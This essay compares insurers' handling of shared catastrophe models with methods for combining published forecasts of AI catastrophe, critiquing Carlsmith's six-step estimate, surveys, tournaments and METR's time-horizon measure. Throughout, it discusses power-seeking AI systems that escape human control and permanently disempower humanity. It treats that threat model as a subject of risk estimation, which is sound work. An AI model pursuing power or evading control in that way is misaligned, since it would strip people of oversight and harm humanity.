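Blending models cannot account for a peril that all of them leave out. Insurers therefore add their own adjustments and call the result their view of risk. Lloyd's, a market made up of separately funded insurance businesses called syndicates, defines the term as a syndicate's whole representation of natural catastrophe risk, including its models, adjustments and assumptions. A syndicate at the lowest level of the Lloyd's framework takes its view largely from a vendor or broker, while one at the highest level runs a continuing research programme on the known weaknesses of its models.

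The simplest adjustment is a percentage loading, such as the 7.7% that Bermuda's insurers added on average in 2015. For Model A, that loading adds about $0.6 million to the average annual loss of $8.3 million. But suppose the insurer also covers factories on a flood plain, and Model A omits floods. If a flood there would cost $100 million and happens about once in 50 years, floods add an average of $2 million a year, more than three times the loading. A percentage loading also leaves a region with no modelled losses at zero. A separate estimate of the missing peril, even a crude one, is better.

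An insurer cannot use a model to show that a peril the model omits is too small to matter. Lloyd's expects its better syndicates to justify which perils are material "without reliance on model output".

In practice many insurers do much less. Araullo's *Underinsurance risk grows as modelling gaps persist* reports on a 2025 survey of insurance executives by the broker Aon. Many of the executives named losses outside the models as one of their main concerns, but only 20% adjusted their view of risk for such losses. Only 27% had a team dedicated to evaluating models, and many relied on their brokers instead. Aon benefits from this finding because it sells this kind of help, but the gap between concern and action is wide.

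Lloyd's also makes every syndicate with material catastrophe risk test what would happen if its models underestimated losses. Under Lloyd's *LCM Forecast Returns 2027* (2026), a syndicate raises all its losses from US windstorms by 25%, recalculates its capital, and then does the same for its next most important peril. Ideally, it raises the damage before applying deductibles. In the earlier example of a house with $60,000 of damage and a $10,000 deductible, 25% more damage raises the insurer's payment by 30%, from $50,000 to $65,000.

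The test measures how sensitive a syndicate's capital is to model error, but RMS's 2011 release raised the industry's 100-year loss by about twice the test's 25%. A syndicate that passes may still be unprepared for an error that large.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Lloyd's also requires syndicates to estimate their losses from disasters that people have chosen, rather than ones drawn from a simulated catalogue. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* include two Atlantic windstorms in a row, a large earthquake in the central United States, terrorism and cyberattacks. Each scenario specifies an event, and the syndicate works out what it would pay. It can use a catastrophe model to estimate the damage from a hurricane, but for a collision between two aircraft it mainly needs to know which policies it has sold. Neither calculation requires the probability of the event, so a mistake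 about how often hurricanes strike cannot affect the result.

Lloyd's limits the estimated loss a syndicate may have in a scenario. Before reinsurance, the loss may not exceed 80% of the syndicate's required capital plus expected profit, and after reinsurance it may not exceed 30%, according to Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026).

Each syndicate must also write two scenarios of its own, covering the largest concentrations of risk that the standard list misses. From 2027 it must name and describe both. Lloyd's generally exempts these two scenarios from the loss limits if the syndicate has its own capital model. That is probably wise, because a syndicate penalized for a severe scenario would have a reason to choose a milder one.

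Scenario tests cover only disasters that someone has thought of. They also don't show how much an insurer should spend to guard against a disaster, because the test is the same whether the disaster happens every 50 years or every 50,000.

One Lloyd's rule does depend on probabilities in the far tail. For syndicates with their own models, total claims at the 500-year level may not exceed 135% of those at the 200-year level. If the insurer in the two-model example covered only hurricanes and bought no reinsurance, the severity blend would give 100% and the frequency blend 150%, so the insurer could go from failing the rule to meeting it just by changing how it averages the models.

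### Averaging three probabilities of disaster

A hurricane model produces a curve, but an AI risk estimate is often a single number. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of the same AI disaster, over the same period, at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 7%, the geometric mean is about 1.3% and the median is 1%. A government that used the arithmetic mean would put the probability more than five times as high as one that used the geometric mean.

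The arithmetic mean is frequency blending applied to a single event. It is the right choice if the three numbers come from rival theories, one of which is true, and we think all three are equally likely. It is also the natural choice for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to it. However, the highest forecast contributes nearly all of the 7% mean. If the lowest forecast fell from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would hardly change.

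The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%. That is reasonable if the forecasters have much the same evidence and their errors multiply, as happens when each estimates a chain of steps and is somewhat too high or too low at each one. Statisticians usually apply it to the odds instead of the probabilities, which here also gives about 1.3%. If new evidence then doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true with the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low forecasts. If the lowest forecaster switched to one in a million, the mean would fall to about 0.13%, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero regardless of the others.

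The median is safest if some forecasters may have answered carelessly or had a different event in mind. But it would stay at 1% whether the highest forecast was 2% or 90%, which is a flaw if the highest forecaster knows something the others don't.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adds that diversity nearly always helps an average of quantities but can harm an average of probabilities. To improve calibration, it recommends trimmed averages, which discard the most extreme forecasts. With three forecasts, trimming one from each end leaves the median.

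None of these rules is correct for every purpose, so anyone who publishes a pooled probability should also give the individual forecasts and the rule used to combine them.

### When the argument may be wrong

Very low estimates raise a further difficulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. Sandberg later worked on the insurance white paper about shared models. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

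P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

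A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York that put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers noticed that the analysis had relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original, so finding a flaw does not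 necessarily mean that the danger was greater.

Physicists have sometimes offered far smaller numbers. One scientist behind the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability.

Ord and colleagues say that a flawed argument for a very low risk is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher. They also allow for flaws in their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the one-in-a-billion figure, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

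The hardest term to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Suppose each of the three AI forecasts has a 10% chance of being badly flawed, and that the probability of disaster would then be 5%. The forecast of 0.1% rises to 0.59%, the forecast of 1% to 1.4%, and the forecast of 20% falls to 18.5%. The arithmetic mean barely changes, from 7% to 6.8%, while the geometric mean doubles to 2.5%. But the 5% is a guess, and if it were 0.1% instead, the lowest forecast would not change. The correction gives good reason to distrust a very low forecast, but it is a poor way to calculate a replacement because the result depends so much on that guess.

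This matters little for larger estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has to defend the main argument, but doesn't have to show that it could hardly be wrong, as someone who puts the risk at one in a million would.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments for safety, so that a disaster can happen only if all of them fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider included three arguments that black holes would not pose a danger.

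### Weighting experts by their test scores

An organiser can test experts and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method. Each expert answers ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. Cooke's method scores how well the results fit this pattern and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts who fall below a threshold get no weight.

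Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets and food safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a standard statistical test of calibration, though most panels had at least one who did. The researchers could not reproduce the differences between experts by randomly shuffling answers within each panel, so the differences were too large and consistent to be luck.

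Critics had complained that Cooke tested his weights on the same questions he used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison, in which his method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The 2019 analysis addresses this objection by setting the weights on about 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

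However, they won by giving narrower ranges. On the withheld questions, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43. A narrower range is worth a small loss of calibration for many purposes, but it may not be for an insurer deciding how much capital it needs to survive, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the losses that would bankrupt it. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight under at least one choice of training questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the researchers used.

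When organisers average experts' best guesses, one extreme answer can determine the result. If nine experts estimate a loss at $10 million and the tenth says $10 billion, the average is about $1 billion, almost all of it due to the tenth expert. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in expert forecasts are very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors occur often enough to keep the average from stabilising. Adding experts then makes the average worse, because a larger panel is more likely to include an extreme answer. He advises organisers to collect a probability distribution from each expert and combine those instead.

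*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that, across 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median cut the average error to 3.8 times the true value, and performance weights cut it to 2.2 times. The first figure exaggerates the problem, because dividing by a true value close to zero produces a huge error. The measure also penalises overestimates far more than underestimates, since a positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%. On a relative measure, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) still found large improvements over averaging medians, of 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights.

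The warning applies to estimates of how many people an AI disaster would kill, how much it would cost or when it might happen. It applies much less to estimates of the disaster's probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A probability for a yes-or-no event is already a complete distribution, so averaging three of them combines distributions, as Cooke recommends. He gives no reason to prefer the median to the arithmetic mean in that case.

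Performance weighting is harder to apply to AI disasters because experts can't answer test questions about other AI catastrophes the way a volcanologist can about other eruptions. An organiser could ask about next year's AI test scores or regulations, but the answers would only show who is overconfident in general, not who is right about whether a very capable system would escape human control. The evidence that skill persists comes from questions within each expert's field.

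Testing forecasters on rare events also takes far more questions than any panel can answer. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a set of independent events and another gives 1%. If none of the events happens, it takes about 330 of them for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by twenty to one. Cooke's studies mostly used between 10 and 20 questions. Without relevant tests, organisers usually go back to weighting experts equally, which is a reasonable default even though the experts on the tested panels differed in reliability.

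## Published estimates of AI catastrophe and the sources they share

Anyone who averages several forecasts of an AI disaster should first check how many of them are independent. Published estimates of the probability run from one in five million to more than three in four, a far wider range than hurricane modellers have produced. But many of these estimates use the same chain of steps or the same survey question, and some of the forecasters have commented on each other's drafts.

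### Carlsmith's six steps

Many people have reworked an estimate that Joseph Carlsmith published while he was at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers one route to disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, engineering and persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. A system with a badly chosen objective might seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith estimates how likely this is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not everyone dies.

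| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
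| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip one of the steps. When he tried low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also rewrote the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep the numbers consistent, so the second result is not an independent check.

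In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new probabilities for the steps, so readers cannot tell whether he had come to expect dangerous AI sooner or to think it would be harder to control. By contrast, when RMS raised its hurricane loss estimates in 2011, insurers could find out which parts of the model were responsible.

### What others built on the six steps

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The twelve overall answers have a median of about 3% and range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who heads an AI safety research institute). The six steps therefore allow very different answers, whereas the list of models that RMS gave its 2008 hurricane panel largely determined the forecast. Random weights on those models produced nearly the same forecast as the scientists' weights.

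Splitting the estimate into six steps can still bias it downward. If someone who knew nothing about the steps gave each one a random probability between 0 and 100%, the product would be below 0.35% half the time and above 10% only about 3% of the time.

People who multiply the probabilities of separate steps also tend to get lower figures than people who estimate the whole risk directly. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but he estimated the overall risk at 65%. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy. Forecasters may set the individual probabilities too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, or because they avoid answers close to 100%. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that the steps frame the question as how to avoid a catastrophe, when people should ask how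 to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, estimate the probabilities of the six steps. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he had for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%, though their median answers multiply to 0.2%. The widest gap was over whether damage on the scale of $1 trillion would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, which they put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. They were, if anything, more inclined than he was to think people would build dangerous systems, but far more confident that people could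 stop them.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the six steps into an interactive program in which users enter their own probabilities and choose how much weight to give each reviewer. It reports a median of 9.15% for the reviewers, about three times the median of their overall estimates. The figure probably comes from multiplying the reviewers' median answers to each step, which also gives about 9%.

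The program also draws an exceedance curve, but for expert opinions instead of losses. According to the curve, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, but three of the twelve reviewers put it at 30% or more. The program fits a distribution to the answers for each step separately, so the curve probably doesn't reflect that a reviewer who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others. A catastrophe model that treated damage to neighbouring houses as unrelated would underestimate large losses for the same reason.

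### One survey, three answers

In 2022 an entrant in an essay contest searched two online forums for published models that assign probabilities to the steps leading to an AI catastrophe. The entrant found Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. This is the best direct evidence that AI risk estimates share a structure, although the search covered only two forums, whose members know each other's work.

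The entrant then asked 42 people from the same community for their probabilities and treated the answers for each step as a distribution instead of a single number. The essay's best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%, far below most respondents' estimates. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord.

Replacing single probabilities with distributions can lower the median risk but does not lower the mean. Suppose a disaster takes two steps, and we think each has a probability of either 10% or 90% but have no idea which. The four combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. If the two probabilities are always high or low together, the mean rises to 41%. The essay is right that most of the possibilities are fairly safe and that a few dangerous ones account for most of the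 risk. That is useful to a funder deciding what to investigate, but the mean is what matters for spending on prevention.

The same author later changed the structure for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. In Carlsmith's model, it matters only whether each step happens, not when. In the new version, an AI takeover could happen only if neither an unrelated catastrophe nor a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI came first. This reduced the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Both figures use the 2022 survey answers, so the whole drop came from the structure. The drop also depends on the assumption that researchers might solve the control problem completely and all at once, which the author admits is unrealistic.

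One survey of 42 people has produced estimates of 1.6%, 6.7% and 9.8%. Readers who find them in separate places might mistake them for three independent pieces of evidence.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They describe four possibilities: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, powerful AI has goals that leave humanity unharmed, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each one works when the earlier ones have failed, then:

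P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

If each of the four layers of protection has a 90% chance of working, the risk is 0.01%. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 24% is the result for five layers instead of four.

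They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must be 75% confident in the remaining two protections combined to get the risk down to 5%. However, their estimate covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, so it could be much higher than Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 without contradicting it.

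Doubting speculative claims lowers the risk estimate in Carlsmith's method and raises it in the survival-story method. A sceptic who gives every speculative claim about the future a 20% chance would get a risk of 0.006% from Carlsmith's six steps but 41% from the four survival stories, where the speculative claims are about how humanity is saved. Neither method shows which claims deserve the doubt.

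Both methods still require several things to go wrong before disaster happens. Soares wanted to reverse this because he thought several things must go right for humanity to survive. If six things had to go right and each had a 50% chance, humanity would have less than a 2% chance of surviving.

Omitted possibilities also make the two methods' estimates differ. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that leaving out routes to disaster makes the estimated risk too low, while leaving out survival stories makes it too high. His example of an omitted survival story is a world with many powerful AI systems, none of them safe, in which each prevents the others from taking over. Adding a category for "everything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't imagined.

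Dung recommends using both methods, with destruction stories giving a lower bound and survival stories an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is a good test, but the bounds hold only if the probabilities in each list are right. If someone gives a survival story a 90% chance when the correct figure is 50%, the upper bound will be five times too low. The two estimates must also cover the same event and years, and nobody has yet published a pair that does.

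### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys and tournaments don't need to divide the risk into steps. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the largest tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in threats to humanity. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived, and a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years.

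*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's mind much.

Both groups saw the same background material for the AI question, which listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. One participant suspected that people treated Carlsmith's figure and a similar one from Ord as the most pessimistic answers they could respectably give. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers. The shared list cannot explain why the superforecasters' estimates were so much lower than the other group's, since copying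 the same source should have brought the two groups closer together.

The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement worry a lot about AI, but it is hard to know whether the movement persuaded them to worry or attracted people who already did.

Among members of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers changed the example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. This 750,000-fold drop is far larger than the difference between specialists and superforecasters. Forecasters who spend months on a question should be less sensitive to wording, but nobody ran the same experiment on them.

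Some participants thought the discussion was much thinner than the tournament's reputation implies, with little argument and careless answers. People have still treated the results as authoritative. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, takes the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as its "gold standard".

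The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that the two groups would change their minds for different reasons. The worried group cared most about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Progress in AI capabilities mattered less to both groups than public debate would suggest.

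### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

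| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the specialists by a factor of two to four. If the four were independent, they would together favour the specialists by a factor of about 65. But faster-than-expected progress explains all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

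The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress are weak evidence that they are right about extinction. In Good Judgment's project, the superforecasters were already more confident than Carlsmith that people would build dangerous systems. The two groups in the tournament were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The group medians were more accurate than individual forecasters, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

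Expertise can sometimes help with forecasts over decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The study was small and deliberately limited to things that change slowly, so it provides little evidence about AI.

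### One survey and the papers that quote it

The best-known survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question has no deadline and combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expects disempowerment but no deaths could answer 90%.

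The survey asked about similar outcomes in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the survey's finding that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the survey's median date for full automation shifted by more than 69 years depending on the question's wording.

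The estimates also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about how far AI will advance. Others suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply, since only 17% of those invited answered an earlier round in 2022. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

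Policy papers also cite the 2023 survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38% of the survey's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 62% gave it less than 10%, though even a 5% risk could reasonably be called significant. The paper also quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Neither quoted statement includes a time frame or specifies how bad the outcome must be.

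### The newest panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safety measures, they thought five risks would still exceed 10%. The 2022 superforecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, a thousandth of that 10% threshold.

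Different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of this gap. The 2025 panel counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so one bad cyberattack could exceed the panel's financial threshold.

The panel's figures are still very high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 85%. But the risks overlap, since an AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings, so the panel's separate answers should not be added up. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first.

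In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, experts answer similar questions repeatedly, so their changing views can be tracked as AI advances. The median expert on the panel expects AI's effects by 2040 to rival those of a "technology of the century", which is a forecast of AI's importance rather than its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, and it also ran and scored the tournament and organised the study of 22 people who disagreed.

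The clearest monoculture is among AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Models released after early March 2026 agreed with one another even more closely than older ones did.

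About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written. Agreement between chatbots from different companies is weak evidence, even though the models did not simply copy the survey, whose median was 5%.

### Is it a monoculture?

The spread of the estimates is the best evidence against a monoculture among AI forecasters. In 2006 all three hurricane modellers raised their estimates by about 40%, but AI forecasters who read the same arguments, sometimes for months, still disagree by factors of a hundred or more. Ben Garfinkel and Soares both commented on drafts of Carlsmith's report before reviewing it, and they estimated the risk at 0.4% and more than 77% respectively.

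Forecasts can disagree without being independent. Each forecast's error is partly shared by all the forecasters and partly the forecaster's own, and the spread between forecasts reveals only the second part. In 2022, the specialists and superforecasters disagreed about AI progress, but both groups underestimated it.

Shared structure is the most likely source of such errors. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) arranges its evidence under claims closely related to the six steps. All the estimates built on those steps leave out disasters in which people deliberately misuse an obedient AI, unless somebody adds them. The estimates also direct attention to the idea that advanced AI will tend to seek power. Some philosophers dispute this idea, arguing that the mathematical theorems meant to support it do not establish what the argument needs. A reviewer can express that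 doubt by giving a step a very low probability, as Thorstad did, but cannot use the steps to estimate a danger they omit. Insurers had the same problem when their models all left out the losses of companies whose suppliers were flooded.

Hurricane models also share a structure, but insurers can test that structure's parts against claims data. Nobody can yet test the last three of Carlsmith's steps this way.

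These estimates also come from a small circle of people. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most are "heavily selected" for being concerned about AI. He thanks Grace, who led the researcher survey, Owain Evans, who worked on the insurers' white paper, and Rohin Shah for their comments. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gave his own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. Shah's figure would support Carlsmith's 5% more strongly if Shah had also chosen his own steps.

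Sceptics may also share errors. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where little usually changes within a year or two, so they may all be too slow to expect something new.

AI disaster estimates are therefore more varied than hurricane estimates were in 2006, but they answer only a few questions, and most of the estimates with explicit steps are based on one report. A model with different steps would probably tell us more than another reviewer's numbers for the same six steps.

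### What an audit would record

An auditor could find much of this sharing without deciding who is right. For each estimate, the auditor would record the exact event and deadline, any earlier work that supplied the steps or wording, the funders, and the people who commented on drafts. The auditor would also record which forecasts respondents saw before they answered, how organisers recruited them, and how many people declined, and would check whether the same people answered for several panels. Organisers could give respondents code numbers to protect their privacy. The table shows how much of this information is published.

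| Estimate | Event and deadline | Result | Known shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Comments from people behind other estimates |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Same | 1% | Carlsmith's six steps |
| Contest essays | Out-of-control AI catastrophe | 1.6%, 6.7% and 9.8% | Carlsmith's steps and one survey of 42 people |
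| Tournament specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | List of seven earlier forecasts |
| Tournament superforecasters | Same | 0.38% | Same list |
| Researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | None clearly documented |
| Language models | Same | 10% | The survey's question, and probably much of the same training text |

The auditor could then remove every estimate that depends on one source and pool the rest again, separately for each kind of event. If removing the estimates that depend on the six steps changed the pooled figure a great deal, that figure would depend heavily on one person's choice of structure. But this test cannot find an error that every source shares. It would have missed the tournament's underestimate of AI progress, because the forecast would still have been too low with either group removed.

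## Forecasts that moved when a shared measure of AI progress was revised

Many people who forecast when AI will become dangerous rely on the same chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It shows the length of the tasks the newest models can complete. In 2026 METR changed the tasks behind the chart, corrected a calculation error and warned that its results for the strongest models had become unreliable. One of the best-known forecasts of AI progress moved three times that year. METR's revisions are the closest AI equivalent to a new version of a hurricane model, although changes to the forecast's equations had already moved its date by more than those revisions did.

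### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calls its measure the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For some tasks it has only experts' estimates. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is:

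P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute one, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The curve averages very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

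All the tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, and METR times people who are new to the work. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### What METR changed in 2026

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its measure of AI progress, which kept the old method but added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary, puts the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months.

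Much of that acceleration was visible before the tasks changed. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 135 days (4.4 months) that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. So version 1.1 and the models released since August account only for the further drop from about 4.4 months to 3.6.

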